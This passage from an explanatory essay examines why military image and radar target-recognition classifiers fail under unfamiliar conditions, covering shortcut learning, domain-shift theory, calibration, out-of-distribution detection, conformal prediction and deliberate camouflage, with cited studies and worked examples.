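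He then repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger dataset that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicle blacked out, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The position of the blacked-out square alone could not account for this result, because a network that saw only the position scored 5.2%.

Shaya tested the shortcut in new places by training networks on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then testing them on images of a factory, a city and woodland.

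| What the network sees | Accuracy, training scenes | Accuracy, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Hiding most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by eight points, so the background had been causing some of the errors there. But 30.8% is still very poor, and the background can't be the whole explanation. The square was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle took up about 45, so some of the ground was still visible. The vehicle's own echoes may also change with its surroundings. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that tested few network designs, though its MSTAR result agrees with many earlier ones.

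The standard test does not reveal any of this. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each MSTAR image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. They calculated each region's share of the contribution to the network's score for the correct class using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages the change in that score when the region is added to every combination of the others. Across eight networks, the ground's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and the network with the largest ground share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

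This is partly because some vehicles in MSTAR stand out from the ground more than others, and the pattern is the same in the training and test images. When the researchers randomised this contrast, the networks relied less on the ground, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

Even the viewing angle can become a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from some downward angles and tested them on images taken from others, keeping the number of training images fixed. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles didn't help, since each angle then had fewer images.

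He also imitated an incomplete reference library, in which 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten types without such images was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. Every type had the same total number of training images in both cases. The network labelled 89.5% of the ten types' images as one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75% expected from guessing. Shaya suggests that it had learned to associate the look of a steep image with the types it had seen from that angle. Its accuracy on those 30 types was 68.6%, so a user who tested it mostly on them might not suspect a problem.

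### A limit on the error in use

How much can go wrong when a classifier moves from one domain (a source of images, with its own conditions and its own correct labels) to another? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for classifiers that choose between two labels. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that a training method can produce, $S$ the training domain and $T$ the domain of use. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

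$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

This leaves out an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

The first term, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the classifier's error in the training domain. Engineers measure it on labelled images that they kept out of training.

The second term depends on the divergence between the two domains, $d_{H\Delta H}$. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree about some fraction of training images and some fraction of field images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of classifiers in $H$. Calculating it doesn't require labels, because it only compares classifiers with each other. In practice, researchers approximate it by training another classifier to tell training images from field images. The better this classifier does, the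 larger the estimated divergence.

The third term is the combined error of the best joint classifier, the one in $H$ that does best on both domains together:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in H} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ does well in both places. This happens when the same picture should be labelled differently in each, for example because both armies drive the same model of tank. It can also happen when the sensor is too coarse to show what separates the classes. Calculating $\lambda$ requires $\varepsilon_T(h')$, the share of field images that a candidate classifier gets wrong. That share can't be measured without correct labels for field images, which unlabelled drone footage doesn't provide, however much of it there is.

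Engineers tend to assume that $\lambda$ is small because a person can recognise the objects in both places. This is reasonable for street photographs but less convincing for radar images, which even analysts struggle to interpret. A person's ability to recognise the objects also doesn't prove that some classifier in $H$ can do the same.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can guarantee success without labels for the field images, even if the training and field images look almost the same and the correct label for each image never changes. In one example, each image is reduced to a single number, and the available classifiers can only cut the number line at one point and give each side a label. The training images, all trucks, have the values 1, 3, 5 and so on, while the field images, all tanks, have the values 2, 4, 6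 and so on.

No value has two labels, and the two sets are spread along the line in nearly the same way, so the divergence between them is tiny. Each set also has its own perfect classifier. Yet a classifier trained on the first set labels everything a truck and is wrong about nearly every image in the second. The example is artificial, and real data are rarely this extreme, but it shows that unlabelled images from the field are not guaranteed to be enough.

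The limit is still useful as a warning. If a classifier with a low training error fails badly in use, the divergence or $\lambda$ must be large. In Shaya's experiment, anyone could have seen from unlabelled images that a factory yard doesn't look like bare sandstone. A small divergence is less informative, because $\lambda$ could still be large.

Practical methods for estimating accuracy in the field without labels have a similar weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of them and found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations. When it tested five of the methods on one object category at a time, which removes the strong link between cue and label, the estimates ranked networks fairly well.

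### Accuracy on the line

An upper limit covers the worst case, and real systems may do much better. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 classifiers of many kinds and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed. They plotted the two accuracies against each other. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line:

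$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in use}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy in training domain}) + b.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a rise from 50% to 51%. The fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for a fresh collection of photographs made in the same way as the original, 0.990 for photographs with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Classifiers often lost much of their accuracy on the new images, but their ranking mostly stayed the same. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of data rarely moved a classifier off the line, though it did change its position along it.

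This helps a buyer choose between two detectors, since the one with the better test score will usually be better in the field as well. But judging whether either is good enough requires knowing $a$ and $b$, and finding them takes labelled images from the field.

The pattern also has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues found themselves. Classifiers that detected tumours with about 95% accuracy in slides from familiar hospitals had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The fit dropped to 0.44 with random noise in photographs, but rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images. Their mathematical model suggests an explanation, because in it the line appears when the change rescales the natural variation in the data evenly and the direction of the change is unrelated to the classifiers being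 tested. An opponent who studies a classifier and tailors the change to it breaks the second condition.

Networks that are more accurate on familiar data can even be less accurate on unfamiliar data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this for handwritten digits and satellite images when the training data combine wrong labels with irrelevant features. To fit every training label, including the wrong ones, a network has to use the irrelevant features, which raises its accuracy on familiar data but lowers it on unfamiliar data. Stopping the training of the satellite-image networks before they had memorised the wrong labels restored the usual pattern, in which both accuracies rise together.

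Salaudeen and colleagues make the broadest challenge, arguing that the line can result from combining different images. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of networks and searched the unfamiliar images for the largest group on which networks that were more accurate on familiar images did worse, with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Unfamiliar images | Largest group where better networks do worse |
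|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

The correlation between accuracy in the original setting and accuracy in the new hospital system was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays, but −0.60 in the group of 55,000.

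Searching thousands of images for a negative correlation could turn one up by chance, so the team searched with one set of networks and measured the result on another. The correlation was near zero on the images that networks most often got wrong, so the groups found by the search aren't simply the hardest images. The search found only a small group in the sketches, which suggests that it doesn't succeed everywhere. But it looks for the worst group, and a real deployment might involve a more favourable mix of images.

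*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers a reason why the line turned up so often. Its audit found that most of the leading test sets don't include the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful. If snow appears with wolves in both the training and the test photographs, a network that relies on snow does well on both. The line disappears when the link between cue and label weakens or reverses enough in the new data. A detector moved from a test range to the front may well face such a change.

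### Training on the whole web

These errors may be limited to networks trained on a narrow range of images. Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions of images from the web, taken in many kinds of weather and from many angles, which could leave few conditions unfamiliar to them. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, does very well on the older tests of unfamiliar images.

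Those tests may no longer measure how well a model generalises, however. One of them, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, bad weather and compression faults to clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection of web images. A model that has already seen thousands of blurred photographs can recognise another one without generalising.

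A detector can work well because the conditions it meets are familiar from its training, but relying on familiarity becomes a problem when it meets a condition that images from the web don't cover. The evidence on how well models handle such conditions is mixed. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak, 2023) reports that when CLIP was retrained without the images that were too similar to those in the tests, its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. Broad training therefore seems to teach a model more than how to recognize near-copies of images it has seen.

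*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-style models under distortions typical of six fields of use and found that their robustness varied widely. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on images with misleading cues, aiming to stop them from relying on shortcuts. The models improved on such images, even when the kind of cue was new to them, but did worse on ordinary images. Both were small models of an earlier generation, and larger ones may not show this trade-off.

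Shaya tested a version of the same reply for radar. He compared SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with his usual network, which was first trained on photographs. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR, six points more than the other network, so it made more use of the ground. On whole images, both scored 99.1%. In the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X scored only 16.8%. But 180,000 images is tiny compared with the web, so this result can't show what a web-sized radar collection would do. Such a collection is unlikely to exist soon for the vehicles and sensors of a current war.

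Large training sets also make a fair test harder to design. *OODBench* (2026) points out that for models with such broad training, the border between familiar and unfamiliar data is poorly defined, and that finding unfamiliar data is a basic difficulty. A developer who can't search the training set can't be sure that the test conditions are new to the model, so a good result may not show that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

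### Drift after fielding

So far the conditions of use have been different from those of training but fixed. They also change after a system enters service, which engineers call drift. In the invented example, if $s$ is the share of images with snow, the detector's accuracy in per cent is

$$98 - 38\,s.$$

If a unit takes the detector to the front in October, when the share of snow $s$ is 5%, its accuracy starts at 96.1%. By January, when $s$ is 80%, accuracy has fallen to 67.6% with the same software. The unit can track this drift fairly easily because it can estimate $s$ from the weather and already knows the detector's accuracy in each condition. A change in the base rate can also lower the detector's precision.

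Changes in the objects themselves are harder to track. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the examples of uniforms that change during a war and surroundings that look less like the training data the longer the fighting lasts. The paper comes from Encode Justice, a group that campaigns on AI policy, and contains no measurements, but the mechanism it describes is ordinary distribution shift. If crews weld metal cages onto their tanks, the 98% figure for desert is out of date, and finding the new figure requires new labelled images.

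Measurements over time do exist for civilian satellite images. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers on images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018. The classifiers' accuracy ranking hardly changed, so a user in 2013 could have picked the best one for the later years, but could not have known how accurate it would be. Buildings and land also change slowly in satellite images, and nobody is disguising them to confuse a classifier.

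The standard response to drift is to retrain the model on recent images, but this can happen only as fast as people can label them. A company that sorts photographs can pay people to check a sample every week. Labels are harder to check in a war, because the people who could identify a vehicle may be on the other side of the front line, and a strike can destroy the evidence along with the vehicle.

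## Whether a system can tell that its input is unfamiliar

If nobody can label images from the front quickly enough to catch a failing classifier, the classifier could at least output a warning with its label, so that the rest of the system can avoid acting on doubtful images. Most classifiers already output a confidence score, like the 0.83 in "pedestrian, 0.83", which looks like such a warning.

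### Where the confidence score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one number, called a logit, for each label on its list. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier outputs the label with the largest $p_k$, and that $p_k$ is its confidence score. With logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", it outputs "tank" with 84% confidence.

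Softmax only compares the listed labels with each other, so a combine harvester that has more in common with a tank than with a truck or a bus can get a high score for "tank". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog as a truck if some of the dog's features happen to match those that distinguish trucks from cars, because its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from both.

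The score can even rise as the input gets further from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the logits eventually change at constant rates, so the largest one keeps pulling away from the rest and the confidence approaches 100%. In the example above, doubling the logits raises the confidence from 84% to 98%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but an opponent can still search for images that produce high confidence.

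Training also raises the confidence score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further by making the network more confident. They found that the networks of the time were more accurate than those of a decade earlier, but their confidence exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin.

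### Measuring calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of its labels with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. To check this, engineers sort labelled test images into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct labels. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the differences, giving each group $m$ a weight equal to its share of the images:

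$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|.$$

Here is an invented classifier, tested on 1,000 images in summer and 1,000 in winter.

| Average confidence in group | Summer images | Correct in summer | Winter images | Correct in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 200 | 50% |
| 80% | 200 | 78% | 300 | 60% |
| 96% | 700 | 95% | 500 | 70% |

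In summer, the ECE is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.1$ percentage points. In winter, it is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 26 = 21$ points. The classifier's average confidence falls only from 89% to 84%, while its accuracy falls from 88% to 63%.

The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$. With $T = 2$, the 84% for "tank" becomes 63%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't affect accuracy, because the label stays the same. Engineers choose $T$ using labelled images held out of training, and Guo and colleagues assume that these come from the same distribution as the images the system sees in use. A $T$ chosen with summer images therefore can't be relied on in winter.

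A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score either. If the classifier gave every winter image 63% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help find its errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) therefore measures how well scores work as probabilities separately from how well they rank correct labels above wrong ones.

### The US Air Force test

The best-known military example of misplaced confidence rests on a few spoken remarks made in 2021 by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force. He described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile, using data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then looked for several missiles, using data from a different sensor with a view from almost directly above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had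 a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

The Air Force doesn't appear to have published a technical report on the test. Defense One's article doesn't give the program's name, the number of images or the definition of a correct answer. It's also unclear whether 90% was the average confidence score or the share of cases in which the score was high. If it was the average, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 percentage points.

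The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the remarks can't show which change caused the poor performance. Shaya's radar experiments suggest that the angle alone could have caused much of it. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test. The story is decent evidence that a military program once failed this way, but it provides very little evidence about how often this happens.

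### Four ways to flag unfamiliar images

The simplest method uses the confidence score itself and flags an image when

$$\max_k p_k(x) < \tau.$$

Engineers often set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of familiar images pass. But a familiar image can have a low score because it shows both a truck and a bus, and an unfamiliar image can have a high score. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the 95% setting, methods based on the logits let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

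A second approach measures distance in feature space. Just before it computes the logits, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers, its features $e(x)$. Engineers record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how the features vary around these averages. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

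A large distance $d(x)$ flags the image as unfamiliar. This method fails when the network never learned the features that would distinguish the new object from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the distance separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. Larger networks have more useful features, but the distance combines them with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than 10 points on average, but choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, which engineers don't have in advance.

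Engineers can also train $M$ networks from different random starting points and look for disagreement. Write $\bar p$ for the average of their outputs and $H$ for entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. Then

$$I(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p_m(x)\big)$$

is large when each network is sure of its label but the labels differ. If all of them confidently label the harvester a tank, $I(x)$ is close to zero. This could easily happen, because networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut. More data doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues tested a related method, which considers a range of possible settings for a network's last layer, and it got worse at detection as the familiar training data grew. The extra data narrowed the range of settings, leaving less room for disagreement.

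The last option is a separate monitor. One kind estimates how probable an image is under the training data and flags the image when this estimate, $\hat p(x)$, is below a threshold $\tau$. But Li and colleagues found that models that fitted pictures of faces better weren't consistently better at detecting pictures of other things. Such a monitor can flag images that resemble the training data and miss ones that don't.

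Another kind of monitor looks for signs of failure instead. The one in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) computes a failure score $U_t$ at each moment while a robot works, and raises an alarm if

$$\max_t U_t > \delta.$$

The researchers set $\delta$ so that a successful run in familiar conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. That guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, where they could only measure how many failures the monitor caught.

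A network trained with an extra "anything else" class can still fail to recognise unfamiliar inputs that resemble its familiar classes. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

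A detector may also fail to draw a box around an unfamiliar object, and a monitor that only checks boxes will then miss the object too. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors, therefore counts both the unknown objects that a detector overlooks and those it mistakes for known ones.

### Recent benchmark results

The most common measure is AUROC, which *DAVIS* (2026) explains as the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher score than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. Benchmarks also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

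Results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the familiar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.56% and an FPR95 of 4.33% on clearly different images. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 96.74% on pictures of textures and wrongly accepted 18.17% of them as familiar. On NINCO, whose objects are closer to ImageNet's classes, its AUROC was 84.16% and it wrongly accepted 60.90%. The NINCO result is more relevant to targeting, since the civilian vehicles most at risk are probably those that look like military ones.

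When unfamiliar objects are rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose a drone records 1,000 objects, of which ten are unfamiliar and as hard to detect as those in NINCO. The flagging method catches about four of the ten but also flags about 50 familiar objects, so only about one flag in 14 is correct.

A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original version, and then declined slightly. No method was best for every version. ResNet-50 is small by current standards, but Li and colleagues also tested a much larger model trained on web-scale data. Even a linear classifier fitted to that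 model's features using examples of the unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 95% on a hard set of new classes.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong labels

The purpose of flagging unfamiliar images is to catch wrong labels. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two ways this can fail. A classifier may label an unfamiliar image correctly, in which case rejecting the image makes the system less available for no benefit. It may also mislabel a familiar image, and a monitor that accepts all familiar images will miss the error.

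Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, measured the difference on radar images. The team, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated images with heavy random noise added. They measured the distance from each test image's features to the nearest neighbour in a reference set of noisy simulated images, and flagged the image if that distance was greater than the same distance for 99% of the set's own members. The table gives the range across four networks.

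| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | High |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | High |
| Measured, similar angles | 16–32% | Lower than for simulated images without noise |
| Measured, much steeper angle | 82–96% | Lower |

The simulated images without noise were easier to classify than the measured ones, even though they looked less familiar. At the steep angle, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate. The researchers conclude that such flags can't replace measuring accuracy. They examined only one flagging method in detail but mention similar results with another.

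Detection methods seem to respond to how hard an image is to classify as well as how unfamiliar it is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), every method tested was much better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones the classifier had labeled correctly than from familiar ones it had mislabeled.

A detector in snow should accept a snowy tank as familiar and reject a harvester. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" test, in which degraded images of known classes count as familiar. The two aims can conflict. Li and colleagues found that training a network to be unsure about unrelated images helped it flag most new classes, but reduced its accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates how well a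 system detects unfamiliar images and likely errors together, and allows it to use a separate score for each.

### Selective prediction

A selective classifier gives a label only if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. Its performance has two parts, the share of cases it accepts (its coverage) and the error rate among them:

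$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all cases}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{accepted and wrong}}{\text{accepted}}.$$

Raising the threshold normally lowers both the share of inputs a classifier accepts and its error rate on them. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Geifman and El-Yaniv, whose classifier accepted 60% of ImageNet's images with an error rate of 2%. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses, which would be far too lenient for a weapon.

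In the invented example above, suppose engineers accept only the group with the highest confidence. In summer, that group contains 70% of the images and has an error rate of 5%. In winter, the same threshold accepts 50% of the images, with an error rate of 30%. The drop in coverage gives some warning, but engineers need labels to see the rise in errors.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct label before any wrong one. If a classifier is right on a share $a$ of all images, a perfect ranking at coverage $c$ has an accuracy of

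$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right).$$

In winter, $a$ is 63%, so a perfect ranking would make no errors at 50% coverage. The invented classifier's 30% error rate comes entirely from ranking wrong labels too high. Recalibration barely helps, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which images are accepted at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly, but Rabanser and Papernot found that it made little difference. Averaging five networks improved the ranking more than anything else they tried, so ensembles can help catch errors on familiar data, even though the networks in an ensemble may agree on an unfamiliar object. In their tests, selective classifiers fell further short of a perfect ranking as photographs became more degraded, and also on tumour slides from a new hospital.

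### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Engineers take $n$ labelled images that the network didn't train on and give each a score, such as one minus the network's confidence in the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose a cut-off $q$ at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 999 images and $\alpha = 10\%$, $q$ is the 900th score. For a new image $X$, the set $C(X)$ contains every label with $1 - p_k \le q$. Then

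$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger sets. The set for a clear picture might contain only "tank", while the set for a blurred one might contain "tank", "truck" and "bus".

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that the guarantee is also an average. If 90% of images show desert and 10% show snow, sets that contain the right label 95% of the time in desert and 45% in snow still satisfy a 90% guarantee.

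Moving a system from the test range to the front line usually breaks exchangeability. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on data about the noise from wing sections, where conformal prediction gives a range of values instead of a set of labels. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the ranges should contain the true value. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, coverage averaged 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% when they changed the mix of test cases.

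They repaired this by giving more weight to calibration cases that are common in use. The weight of a case is

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

and the cut-off then comes from the weighted scores. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%. The results varied more between splits, because a few heavily weighted cases had a large influence. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

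$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

Suppose 5% of 1,000 calibration images show snow and the rest show desert, but 80% of the images seen in use show snow. Weighting the calibration images to match gives each snowy image a weight of 16 and each desert image a weight of about 0.21, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 78.

*KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the guarantee is exact only when the weights are known. Engineers can estimate them from unlabelled field images, but if the calibration set has no images of snow, there are no scores from snowy scenes to reweight. Reweighting corrects only for covariate shift, so it can't help when the other side starts using captured tanks. *JAWS* (2022) describes a method for unknown changes that uses fixed weights, but the coverage it guarantees falls below the intended level by an amount that depends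 on the change.

A valid guarantee can still be useless. For example, a set that contains every label on a list will always include the right one, provided that it is on the list, but the set doesn't help identify it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) makes the same point about ranges too wide to base a decision on, and argues that the system then needs a way to abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier impossibility results that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about the data or a system that doesn't always act.

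### What happens after the system abstains

Abstaining helps only if the system has a safe default. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle. That works if those sensors can detect obstacles through the same snow. Braking hard for every uncertain detection is also dangerous, particularly on a motorway.

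Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects AI weapons to share driverless cars' poor handling of uncertainty. For a weapon that searches for tanks, holding fire is usually the safest default for civilians, although a drone that holds fire must still land or crash somewhere. A gun that defends a town against missiles has no similarly safe default, because an unrecognised object could be a missile or an airliner. The system could hand the case over to a person, if one is available and has time to look. But handing over every case is "not a success", according to *Certify or Refuse* (2026), a study of guarantees for selective systems, because the system then gives no automatic answers.

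## Deliberate deception of sensors and classifiers

An enemy crew that repaints its truck to confuse a detector will use whichever paint does so best, whereas snow falls on a road regardless of its effect on the detector.

Write $\delta$ for a change to a scene, such as snow or a coat of paint, and $x+\delta$ for the resulting image. Weather draws its changes from a distribution $W$, so the error rate of a classifier $f$ in ordinary use is an average:

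$$E_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim W}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. An opponent picks from a set $\Delta$ of available changes, and the average over changes becomes a maximum:

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\big].$$

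$E_{\text{worst}}$ is the share of images for which at least one available change produces a wrong label. Suppose a crew can choose among 1,000 paint schemes and the detector misses the truck in only one of them. The detector's average error across all the schemes is 0.1%, but its error against a crew that has found that one scheme is 100%. A tester who tries 100 schemes at random has a 90% chance of missing the failure.

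Because an image has so many pixels, deliberate changes can affect a classifier far more than random noise of the same size. A simple classifier might add up $n$ pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either $w$ or $-w$. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by $\varepsilon$, the effects mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. An opponent who knows the weights can choose each pixel's direction so that the effects all add up, which shifts the total by $\varepsilon w n$. With 10,000 pixels, that is 100 times as far, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. Real networks are more complicated, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they behave enough like a weighted sum for this to explain much of their vulnerability.

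Opponents have difficulties of their own. They often don't know the network, and a single coat of paint has to work at many distances and angles. If $t$ stands for the viewing conditions, the best they can do with one pattern is

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x+\delta))\neq y\}\big].$$

Someone who designs a pattern on a computer therefore faces a reality gap too.

### Camouflage, decoys and concealment

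The oldest forms of deception need no knowledge of neural networks. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises the best-known story of their use against one, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre tells in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA's Squad X programme had developed a robot to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

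The network had apparently learned a shortcut, recognising people by how they walk, and the Marines chose movements that its training data didn't include.

The story is thinly documented. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official who had managed Squad X. When Root discussed the programme's lessons in AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, he described drones that tried to identify Marines in various camouflage uniforms, some of which worked well, but didn't mention the game with the robot. Some early press coverage, such as HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, relied on an excerpt from the book that a journalist had posted on Twitter. None of these accounts includes how the robot's alarm was set or whether it still detected people who walked normally that day. If it didn't, the robot may simply have been broken.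 Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.

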